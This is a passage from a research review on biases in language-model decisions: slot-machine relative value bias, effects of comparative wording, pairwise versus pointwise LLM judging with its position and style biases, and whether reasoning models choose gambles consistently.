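| Question with "more" | 20% | 20% |
| Hint with "more" | 28% | 25% |
| Question with "less" | 24% | 31% |
| Hint with "less" | 51% | 58% |

The hint with "less" produced the most wrong "more" answers in the table, which covers the standard problems and so doesn't involve gender or race. Shafiei and colleagues found the same pattern surprising when they added gender or race to the problems, and suggested that the model's associations with those groups might override the hint. A simpler explanation, which also fits the standard problems, is that the hint describes Person A while the answer describes Person B. If Person A often spends less, Person B probably spends more, so the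 model may have inferred "more" from the hint instead of copying the word "less".

Letting the models reason in free text before answering brought most error rates below 30%, although the added words still had a small effect. Reasoning in a fixed data format helped less. In that format, models often did the arithmetic correctly but worded the answer to match the prompt. For example, a model might write that Person A spends less than Person B when the expected answer was that Person B spends more. The benchmark counts this as an error towards "less", although the comparison is correct.

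This kind of error can't occur with the slot machines, because the model answers with a machine's letter and "more" is not a possible answer. MathComp therefore shows that comparative words can influence models, but not that they cause relative value bias.

Evaluative words can also affect choices in bandit tasks. Austin and colleagues gave options names such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive". Qwen3-32B's loss from choosing badly was 9% of the maximum when the best option had the positive name and 29% when the worst option had it, compared with 16% when the names were random strings. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a newer model, the loss was 15% in all three cases. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The models saw only the outcomes of options they chose, so they could settle on an option with an attractive name and never try a better one. The comparison record instead shows the payoffs of both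 machines, whichever one the model picks.

### Counting wins instead of averaging payoffs

GPT-4-Turbo usually chose the 18-dollar machine over the 21-dollar one even with the standard record, which never describes one payoff as more or less than another, so the bias does not require comparison words. GPT-4-Turbo may have worked out for itself which machine won each round. The comparison prompt would save a model that step by stating every result, which would make counting wins easier than averaging payoffs.

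If models count wins, that would also explain why comparisons help in old pairs and hurt in new ones. The record never compares machines from different pairs, so a model may choose between them by how often each one won.

The frequent-winners task from the 2025 study can test whether the models used the size of the stated differences or only the results. In two of its four pairs, the machine that usually wins pays less on average. Hayes and colleagues list the payoffs:

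| Usual winner | Usual loser | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| $27 in 80% of rounds, otherwise $12 | Always $26 | $24 and $26 |
| Always $28 | $27 in 80% of rounds, otherwise $42 | $28 and $30 |

In both pairs, the usual winner's three large losses total 1 dollar more than its 12 wins, so a model that added up the stated differences would choose the other machine, while a model that counted wins would choose the usual winner.

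The transfer test includes 16 choices between a usual winner and a usual loser. In every original pair, one machine pays 2 dollars more on average than the other. A model that averaged the stated differences would therefore rank the four better-paying machines equally, and the four worse-paying ones equally below them. Each group contains two usual winners, so this model would choose the usual winner in half of the 16 choices if it guessed when machines tied. Guessing on every choice or averaging payoffs would produce the same rate, but a model that only counted wins would choose the usual winner every time.

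The four models chose the usual winner 72.1% of the time with the comparison prompt and 57.7% of the time with the standard prompt. Averaging the stated differences cannot explain this increase. The models must have given frequent small wins more weight than their size justified, as they would if they mostly used the statement of which machine won. This result does not completely separate counting wins from responding to the words "more" and "less", because the record used those words to report the results.

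The added text must have pushed Llama-2-70B towards the former winners, because its accuracy on incongruent pairs in the first experiment fell from 60% to 16%. The text also makes each line longer, which might distract a model from the payoffs, but distraction alone should produce random errors, which would move choices towards 50%.

### Copying what people choose

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the bias from human writing in their training text. The strong bias of gemma-7b, which had no chat training, is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with the bias coming from how models process the record.

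*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, copy human choices described in a prompt. In the first study, the prompt described two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and people's preference for one of them, such as choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability.

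In 37.5% of runs, the model took a sure 10 units in the currency people preferred but not in the other currency. When the sure amount was 5 units, half the lottery's value, the model still did this in 17% of runs.

The second study reversed the amounts, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. With currencies of equal value, this shows only that people like having more money. But the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as in the first study, and GPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred them. This closely resembles relative value bias, because the models favoured Tenits even though Tenits had "won" each comparison for a reason that had no bearing on the new choice. The result also fits the idea that models carry the winner of one comparison over to the next.

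The other studies concerned *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. When the prompt described people as loss-averse, the models rejected more gambles, and a description of 43 people had about as much effect as one of 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models abstracts of scientific papers on loss aversion. After an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed them 1.79 times as heavily. After one reporting a ratio of 1.07, GPT-4o's ratio was 1.04. The effect on Qwen was much smaller, with ratios of 1.17 and 1.05. These prompts included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which may partly explain why the models copied the abstracts.

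Yechiam and Tarabeih present copying as an origin of decision biases in language models. But their experiments changed the prompt, not the training data, so they show that models copy choices they have just read about. The slot-machine record describes no human choices to copy. Models could still have learned relative value bias from their training text, but this study does not test that.

### Repeating earlier choices

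In people, habit may account for part of the bias. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) reports nine new tasks with about 350 people, along with the reanalysis of six older datasets. Its learning model adds a repetition score to each option's estimated value. After each choice, the scores change as follows:

chosen option: new score = old score + η · (1 − old score)

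other options: new score = old score + η · (0 − old score)

Here η sets how fast the habit forms. The score depends only on what the person chose, not on the reward. This model fitted the data better than every alternative the study tested, including several based on relative value.

The most direct evidence comes from changing how often people saw each pair. Three of the tasks included two equally good options, one learned alongside an option close to it in value and the other alongside a much worse one. When both pairs came up 30 times, 73% of people first chose the option learned alongside the much worse one. In another task, where the closely matched pair came up 50 times and the other pair 30 times, only 29% did. If people chose by relative value, this preference would not have reversed, because that option still had the larger advantage over the one it was paired with.

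But the 20 extra rounds also gave the other option more chances to win. If outcomes were independent, it would have paid off when its rival did not in about 17 or 18 rounds, compared with 12 or 13 for the option with the weaker rival. Someone who counted these wins without adjusting for the number of rounds would show the same reversal even without a habit.

In the January 2024 language-model experiment, the record did not show the model's choices, so habit cannot explain the bias there. The order of the two machines on each line did not reveal those choices either, because it matched the order in which the program had offered the machines.

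This may be different for an agent whose prompt includes a log of its own actions. Wang and colleagues gave their models such a log, and the models rarely switched planets. A tendency to repeat earlier choices in the log could add to any effect of the comparisons.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Small changes to the record could test whether the models respond to the words or count wins. The table gives each explanation's predictions.

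| Change to the comparison record | If the words steer choices | If the model counts wins |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the higher payoff with a neutral symbol and leave out "more" and "less" | The added bias disappears | The added bias remains |
| State the size of the difference but not which machine was ahead | The added bias disappears | The added bias mostly disappears |
| Have the machines charge money, so that "more" is worse | The model favours machines that cost more than their partners | The model favours machines that cost less than their partners |

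The version with charges would be the most informative, because the two explanations predict opposite choices there. Stating only the size of the difference would test whether the number has an effect of its own, but would not show which explanation is right.

Another control would compare each payoff with a fixed standard instead of with the other machine. If the standard were 10 dollars, which is below every payoff in the eight-machine task, every payoff would be recorded as "more", so the word could not favour any machine. The stated differences would average 8 dollars for the 18-dollar machine and 11 for the 21-dollar machine. If the model then chose the 21-dollar machine, the problem would be comparing each machine only with its partner, not comparison itself.

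Researchers could test for habit by adding the model's own choices to half of the records and leaving everything else the same. They could also show one pair more often than another without recording any choices. If the model then preferred the winner of the more frequent pair, that would suggest it was counting wins without allowing for the number of rounds.

The training-text explanation is harder to test because researchers would need to control what a model learns from. They could train small models on artificial payoff records that contain no human choices. If these models also favoured former winners, that would show the bias can arise without human writing.

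No published study appears to have run these controls on relative value bias. The closest is by Austin and colleagues, who compared meaningful option names with random strings. They also tested a warning to the models that the names might be misleading. The warning usually reduced losses when the names were misleading and increased them when the names were helpful, but the effect's size varied widely between models and tasks.

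## Judging options together or one at a time

Comparing options can improve or distort a language model's judgement. In the slot-machine tasks, comparing each machine's outcome with the outcome of the other machine in the pair lowered accuracy once the pairs changed. But when models rate sums of money, seeing other sums makes their ratings far more proportional to the amounts. When they judge written answers, seeing two side by side often helps them find the better one, but it also makes them more likely to prefer an impressive style, and the order of the answers can determine which one they choose.

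### Rating sums of money alone and together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose money, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The prompt described a lottery with a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated amount, from £0.20 to £12. The ratings describe how a model answers such a question and are not evidence that it feels anything.

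In one condition, the model rated each outcome in a separate prompt. In another, each prompt also listed the model's earlier answers. In the third, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes, and the model rated them together.

Marks and Vollberg summarized the ratings of gains with a curve, and used another of the same form for losses:

rating = β · xᵖ

Here x is the amount in pounds, β is the rating of a £1 win, and p is the curvature exponent. If p is 1, ratings are proportional to money, so doubling the prize doubles the rating. If p is 0.2, doubling the prize raises the rating by only 15%. The table shows the curve fitted to ratings of gains by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

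| How Kimi K2.5 saw the outcomes | Exponent | Rating of a £1 win | Rating of a £10 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.20 | 18 | 29 |
| With its earlier answers in view | 0.56 | 11 | 40 |
| All together | 0.96 | 5 | 42 |

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano followed the same pattern. Across both models, and for both gains and losses, the exponent was 0.16–0.20 when outcomes were rated alone, 0.34–0.56 when earlier answers were visible, and 0.87–0.98 when outcomes were rated together. In a second task, about stock prices rising or falling by some percentage, the exponents were 0.26–0.43, 0.52–0.68 and 0.98–0.99, in the same order.

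Only these two models were tested in all three conditions. Seven other chat models rated outcomes only one at a time, and their exponents were also low. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest exponent and gave a 20-pence win almost the same rating as a £12 win.

Rating everything together also changed the answer from a single number to a numbered list, which might by itself encourage a model to spread its ratings out. The condition with earlier answers in view is better evidence that comparison matters, because the model still gave one rating at a time. However, the average exponent for that condition combines very different runs. In some, the ratings were nearly proportional to money, while in others they jumped to a high level for small amounts and then stayed there.

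Another possible explanation for GPT-5-nano's ratings in the joint condition is that the model repeated the stated amount in some trials. Rating a £5 win as 5 and a £10 win as 10 gives an exponent of exactly 1 without any comparison. The model's fitted curve gives a £12 win a rating of only about 18 out of 50, so it did not spread its ratings over the scale. The quality checks covered several problems, including repeated amounts, and flagged more than a negligible number of trials only in this condition. Removing those trials did not change the overall conclusions, but Kimi K2.5 is the clearer example of the effect.

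The ratings that models gave to options together are closer both to what would maximize average payoff and to how people choose. Suppose an agent used its ratings to choose between a sure £5 and a 50% chance of £12, which is worth £6 on average. With an exponent of 0.2, half the rating of £12 is well below the rating of £5, so the agent would take the sure £5. With an exponent of 0.96, it would take the gamble. The standard estimate of the human exponent, which comes from people's choices, is about 0.88, much closer to 0.96 than to 0.2.

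The models' choices did not show the error that their isolated ratings would predict. Five of the nine chat models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average. A choice between a gamble and a sure amount always presents sums of money side by side, which may straighten the curve in the same way. Marks and Vollberg also found no reliable evidence that a model's ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did.

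Comparing options corrected some distortions better than others. Eight of the nine chat models generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses when rating each outcome alone. Rating all the gambling outcomes together removed this difference in GPT-5-nano but made Kimi K2.5 rate losses more strongly than gains.

### Scoring written answers or comparing them

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, both to rank those models and to produce training data. In *pairwise judging*, the judge model sees two answers and picks the better one. In *pointwise judging*, it scores each answer alone, and the answer with the higher score wins.

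In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on two sets of answers that people had already judged. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers by various models, with 1,131 human verdicts. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it. In one pair, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The misleading answer seems more thorough because it lists many uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, but the instruction asks for only one example.

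The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Judge | Ordinary answers, pointwise | Ordinary answers, pairwise | Misleading answers, pointwise | Misleading answers, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Every judge did better with pairwise judging on the ordinary answers and worse with it on the misleading ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36% on the misleading answers is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favored them. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, scored only 2 points lower on these answers with pairwise judging.

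Pairwise judging may have done better on ordinary answers partly because of how the test treated ties. On MT-Bench, two answers with the same score counted as tied, even if the judge leaned slightly towards one. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran another test on 358 pairs that had no ties, using finer scores. For example, if a judge gave a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the answer received 4.4. Pairwise judging still did better for all four judges, by 4 to 12 points.

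Jeong and colleagues suggest that a second answer provides useful context when both answers are honest attempts, but also draws attention to superficial differences. They read a pairwise judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on the misleading answers. In 64 of them, the judge correctly identified what was wrong with the bad answer but gave it too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

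### Assessing each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy, PrePair, that combines the two methods. The judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both assessments in a final prompt and decides which answer is better. The table shows the results on the misleading answers.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|
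| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | 41% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% |

Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% over pairwise judging. This is the average of the judges' relative gains, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rise from 36% to 54% counts as a gain of 50%. In percentage points, the average gain is about 11. That may be slightly too high, because another table in the paper lists Llama 3.1 8B's pairwise accuracy as 61% instead of 49%, which would lower the average gain to 9 points.

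PrePair helped weaker judges most. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points, and scoring each answer alone was still slightly more accurate than PrePair for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On ordinary answers, PrePair lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about 3 points compared with plain pairwise judging and made almost no difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. It also requires two extra model calls for each pair, although a developer can reuse an assessment when the same answer appears in another pair.

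A control version asked for the same two assessments but let the judge see both answers while writing them. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 38% with this version and 54% with PrePair. Writing the assessments with both answers in view hardly helped this judge, so the improvement came mostly from keeping the answers apart. GPT-4o scored the same with either version.

The Expected Outcomes version of the slot-machine prompt is similar, because the model also has to state how good each option is in its own right before picking one. However, the models could see the whole record, including the old pairings, when they made their dollar estimates.

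### Adding a feature that should not count

The misleading answers in LLMBar-Adversarial differ from the correct ones in many ways, so when a judge prefers a misleading answer, it is unclear which feature was responsible. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, changed one feature at a time. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The rewrite had to keep the answer's facts and errors. For example, a wrong answer to a puzzle about bus passengers became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

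Tripathi and colleagues found that judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing answers in pairs, but in only 9% when the researchers inferred preferences from separate scores. All three styles had nearly the same effect. The judges were four open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models did not consistently switch less often, since Llama 3.3 70B switched more often than Llama 3.2 3B.

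Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because MT-Bench answers are open-ended and a new style can make an answer clearer. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They produced pairs of answers meant to follow all the rules equally well and differ only in style. They instructed the judges to consider only the rules and allowed ties.

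When judges compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of these pairs. When the same judges scored each answer separately, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs.

Not all of these pairs were equal. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive version describes the Arctic as "no place for the faint of heart". A careful judge should have rejected that version instead of declaring a tie. Such errors could explain some of the missing ties, but not a preference for the assertive version.

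Developers often combine many pairwise verdicts into a public ranking of models, so these preferences can affect rankings as well as single answers. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the ranking. The three models rose sharply when the ranking was based on pairwise verdicts, but their positions changed less when it was based on separate scores.

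### Whether equal scores are robust or merely insensitive

A low rate of switching is not enough to show that scores are good. A judge that gave every answer 6 out of 7 would not be swayed by an assertive style, but it would score bad answers as highly as good ones.

Tripathi and colleagues tested this in their formatting task, using answers that broke one, two or three of the rules. When the answers did not differ in style, pairwise comparison and scoring both usually ranked the compliant answer higher, especially when the other broke several rules. When the faulty answer was also more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for answers that broke one or two rules, but scoring still identified the compliant answer about as accurately as before.

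But separate scores may miss differences that are less obvious than a broken formatting rule. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Over 7,000 pairs of answers, its separate scores tied 60% of the time, while its pairwise verdicts tied only 4%.

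In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had scored the two answers equally, but a set of reference scores favoured one of them. Its pairwise verdicts agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the tied answers were equally good. Agreement was 66% when the reference scores were close and 94% when they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores did not show, including some large ones.

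When picking the better of two answers, comparing them directly achieved 61% of the possible improvement over picking at random, while scoring them separately achieved 21%. But in a stricter test with four answers, where Landesberg counted the cost of every comparison, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

How insensitive the scores are also depends on the judge. Landesberg had five models score four answers to each of about 500 prompts, then picked the answer each model scored highest. GPT-5.2's picks achieved 69% of the possible improvement over random picking, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages rely on reference scores that are only a proxy for quality, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some newer judges can score answers one at a time without losing most of the useful information.

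Pairwise judging can also suggest a difference between answers when there is none. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared pairwise judging with scoring each answer separately, using 29 questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On a 10-point scale, the two answers' scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners when they saw the answers together, and on many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner often changed.

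Coarse scores therefore hide small differences that pairwise judging reveals. They keep irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, from affecting a judge's decision, but they also hide real differences in quality.

### When the order of the options decides

When options are shown together, a judge may favour one because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured this by showing four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 was therefore no more consistent than a judge picking at random, which would change its verdict in 50% of pairs.

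Current models vary widely in how much the order of the options affects their verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with their built-in reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, the share of wins for the first position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the test would not reveal Qwen 3 8B's bias, because the model gave almost the same verdicts each time.

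This average can hide order effects in opposite directions. If a judge favours the first answer in half of the pairs and the second in the other half, its average bias is zero, even though the order decides every verdict. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict. For the 16 judges in that test, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were more consistent on JudgeBench.

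A model that is nearly neutral on one task may still be biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4 points on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected the same model's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly balanced on MT-Bench but had one of the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), which asked models to choose between a sound research design and one with a planted flaw.

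In that study, when Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in only one of the two orders, its reasons for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. It could find the flaw, but its choice depended on which design came first, so the errors do not mean that the models were guessing.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found in *Fragile preferences* that the position a model favours can depend on how good the options are. They asked models to choose between wall colours for a child's room and between job applicants' résumés. When both options were good, the models tended to pick the first, and when both were poor, they tended to pick the second. Opposite biases like these can cancel out in an average.

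An order effect would do little harm if it only broke ties between equally good options. Yin and colleagues tested this by repeating the same question at a higher temperature, so that the answers varied. In their example, a model values colour A at 5.0 and colour B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, it always picks the first colour, just as it would if it valued both equally. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction added to the first colour's value, the model picks B 87.5% of the time when B comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. If it valued both equally, it would pick B 50% of the time overall.

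Yin and colleagues applied this test to 12 pairs of colours, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, and found a significant underlying preference in eight. In those pairs, the order had made the model choose an option it otherwise valued less. At temperature zero, nine models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in almost every pair of colours. This is weak evidence of how common such effects are, because Yin and colleagues had selected pairs in which the order changed the choice. The effect remained when the models were allowed to declare a tie.

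Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the possible scores may still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this position bias in scoring with a rubric, where the judge picks a score from a list of options shown together.

### Why comparison helps in some cases and harms in others

The effect of comparing options depends largely on whether the comparison brings in a misleading feature. Sums of money differ only in their amount and in whether they are gains or losses, so no irrelevant feature can sway the model. Written answers also differ in tone, length and apparent thoroughness, and these differences are easier to see side by side. In the slot-machine tasks, the misleading feature is how a machine performed relative to the machine it was previously paired with.

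Newer judges may be less sensitive to some of these features. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. But they measured ordinary differences in length, so their result does not show how those judges would respond to an answer deliberately made more assertive or flattering.

The choice of what to compare can also direct a judge towards the right feature. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) does this during training. For each answer that meets or fails a criterion, the method creates another answer to the same question that does the opposite but is otherwise as similar as possible, so the most visible difference is the one the judge has to learn. Training on these pairs improved small judges that later scored each answer alone.

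Finally, a comparison of two answers is enough for choosing between them, but it can be unreliable when applied to a different set of options. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B preferred answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of the cases they examined. The figure was 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. They also showed the models three answers at a time and replaced one of them, which reversed the models' preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

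In Marks and Vollberg's joint condition, the model compared each sum of money with 39 others that covered the whole range, so its rank among them reflected its actual size. In the slot-machine record, each machine was paired with only one other, so its relative value depended mostly on which machine that was.

Showing the payoffs of all eight machines in every round, along with how many others each one had beaten, could remove this conflict in the eight-machine task. The 18-dollar machine would usually beat only the 15-dollar one, while the 21-dollar machine would usually beat two others. A model that only counted wins would then rank all eight correctly, including the pairs where it now chooses the worse machine because that machine won its earlier comparisons. Hayes and colleagues did not test this format.

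## Whether reasoning before choosing removes the bias

The slot-machine experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all the prompts asked for an immediate choice. Companies have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Such a model could use its chain of thought to calculate each machine's average payoff and compare the averages before choosing a machine.

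No published study appears to have rerun the comparison prompt on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the bias that Hayes and colleagues found persists in models that reason before choosing. The evidence below is indirect because it comes from other tasks in which wording or format changes a model's decisions.

It is unclear what a rerun that let models reason before choosing would find. A model can do the arithmetic easily if it has room to write it down, but it may calculate the wrong thing. A comparison record shows the winner of every round, so a reasoning model might count wins and use the count to justify choosing the 18-dollar machine over the 21-dollar one.

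### Reasoning models and payoff histories

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of gambles, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026). It tested 20 models, six of them intermediate training stages of the open Olmo 3 family, on three pairs of options. In one pair, the model chose between a certain $3,500 and an 80% chance of $5,000, which is worth $4,000 on average.

Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option and left the model to work out the odds. Ge and colleagues also turned the gains into losses, swapped the order of the options, and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. This made 324 questions per model, and they asked each one ten times. They also gave the same gambles to 360 people.

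Choices by the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always maximizes average payoff. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the selected gambles are ones where people often don't maximize average payoff. Changing the order, or presenting gains as losses, had little effect on the reasoning models but a large effect on the conversational ones.

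The histories are most relevant here because they resemble the slot-machine record. Ge and colleagues fitted a choice model with a consistency parameter similar to the inverse temperature β described earlier. It ranges from 0.01, close to random choice, to 1,000, and can differ between gains and losses.

| Model | Type | Stated odds, gains / losses | Histories, gains / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 |
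| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 / 244 | 4.8 / 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Conversational | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 / 42 | 2.6 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |

These numbers are meaningful only as rough sizes, because several are at the limits of the scale and Ge and colleagues warn against reading them as precise estimates. But histories made most of the conversational models far less consistent, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed largely consistent. With histories, GPT-5.1's settings for payoffs and probabilities were 1.01 and 0.99, where 1 means no distortion. It behaved almost exactly like a program that averages each list and picks the one with the higher average.

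Smaller reasoning models were less consistent when given histories instead of stated odds. With stated odds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was highly consistent, at 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses. With histories, these figures dropped to 7 and 0.8. The larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking stayed above 580 for both. Ge and colleagues conclude from comparisons within the Qwen and Olmo families that training for mathematical reasoning distinguishes the two groups. The models with this training also write out their steps, so the comparison can't show which of the two causes the difference.

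This is good evidence that large reasoning models can extract averages from a list of outcomes. It is weaker evidence about relative value bias, because the prompt listed each option's payoffs separately. The slot-machine record puts two machines' outcomes in the same round, and separating them corrected most of GPT-4-Turbo's errors even without reasoning. Ge and colleagues' histories also contained no earlier pairings that could mislead a model.

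### Longer thinking on questions with nothing to calculate

A later study, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), found no benefit from reasoning, although it tested two of the same reasoning models as Ge and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. It used 30 management scenarios covering six biases, including framing and anchoring (being drawn towards a number that happens to be mentioned). Each scenario had a control version and a version with an irrelevant feature added. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between the two versions, as a share of the scale's range. If the average on an 11-point scale moved from 5 to 8, the score would be 3/10, or 0.3.

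Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, measuring the size of each shift but not its direction. The average shift was 0.24 for GPT-5.1 with thinking off and 0.30 with it on. It was 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3, a conversational model, and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Across all four model families, reasoning increased the average shift by 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.07. This is consistent with no effect, and any reduction is probably too small to be useful.

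The models did only a modest amount of thinking, however. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used only about 117 on average whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model used more, typically 1,300 to 1,600, but their scores did not reliably fall as their token use rose.

Many of the shifts also ran opposite to the human bias, and only anchoring moved the models in the same direction as people. A model can therefore be sensitive to irrelevant wording without making the human error, and a test that looks only for human-like answers would miss that sensitivity.

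The two studies probably got different results because they used different kinds of question. A model can compute the averages of Ge and colleagues' gambles, whereas a management scenario requires a judgement that no calculation would settle. The arithmetic problems in MathComp fit this explanation, since free-text reasoning removed most of the errors there. If the explanation is right, reasoning should also help in the slot-machine task, because averaging the record gives the right answer.

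Asking an ordinary chat model to reason is also different from using a model trained to reason. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), when four small open models had to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated effect of an option's position grew in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen 3 8B it grew and changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The models also chose more predictably overall, which may account for part of the increase. But reasoning clearly did not make them indifferent to order, whereas Ge and colleagues' reasoning models nearly were.

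### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Being able to compute the average payoff of each gamble does not guarantee that a model will decide consistently. A preregistered 2026 experiment, described in a forum post with a draft paper, tested whether models rank gambles the same way when choosing between them as when pricing them. The experiment used 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

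Most of the gambles came in pairs, such as an 80% chance of 10 dollars and a 20% chance of 40 dollars. Both are worth 8 dollars on average. In one request, the model chose between the two. In two other requests, with no memory of the first, it named a selling price for each gamble alone. Preferring either gamble is defensible, but choosing one and putting a higher price on the other is inconsistent.

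Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and h the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. Then:

inconsistency rate = c · (1 − h) + (1 − c) · h

If the model chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time but prices it higher only 40% of the time, the rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%.

In the main format, the rate fell from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7% at the highest. It fell in all four models, most in Claude Opus 4.7 and least in GPT-5.5.

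A model that answered every question at random would score 50%, so the first figure alone could come from guessing. Two further results show that the models were not just guessing. First, most of the inconsistency ran in one direction. At the lowest settings, 38.9 of the 48.4 points came from choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher, the pattern psychologists found in people in the 1970s. The second result is the minimum disagreement that must remain even if the choices and prices are matched up as favourably as possible. In the example above, this minimum is the difference between 90% and 40%, or 50 points. For a model that guessed, it would be close to zero with enough answers.

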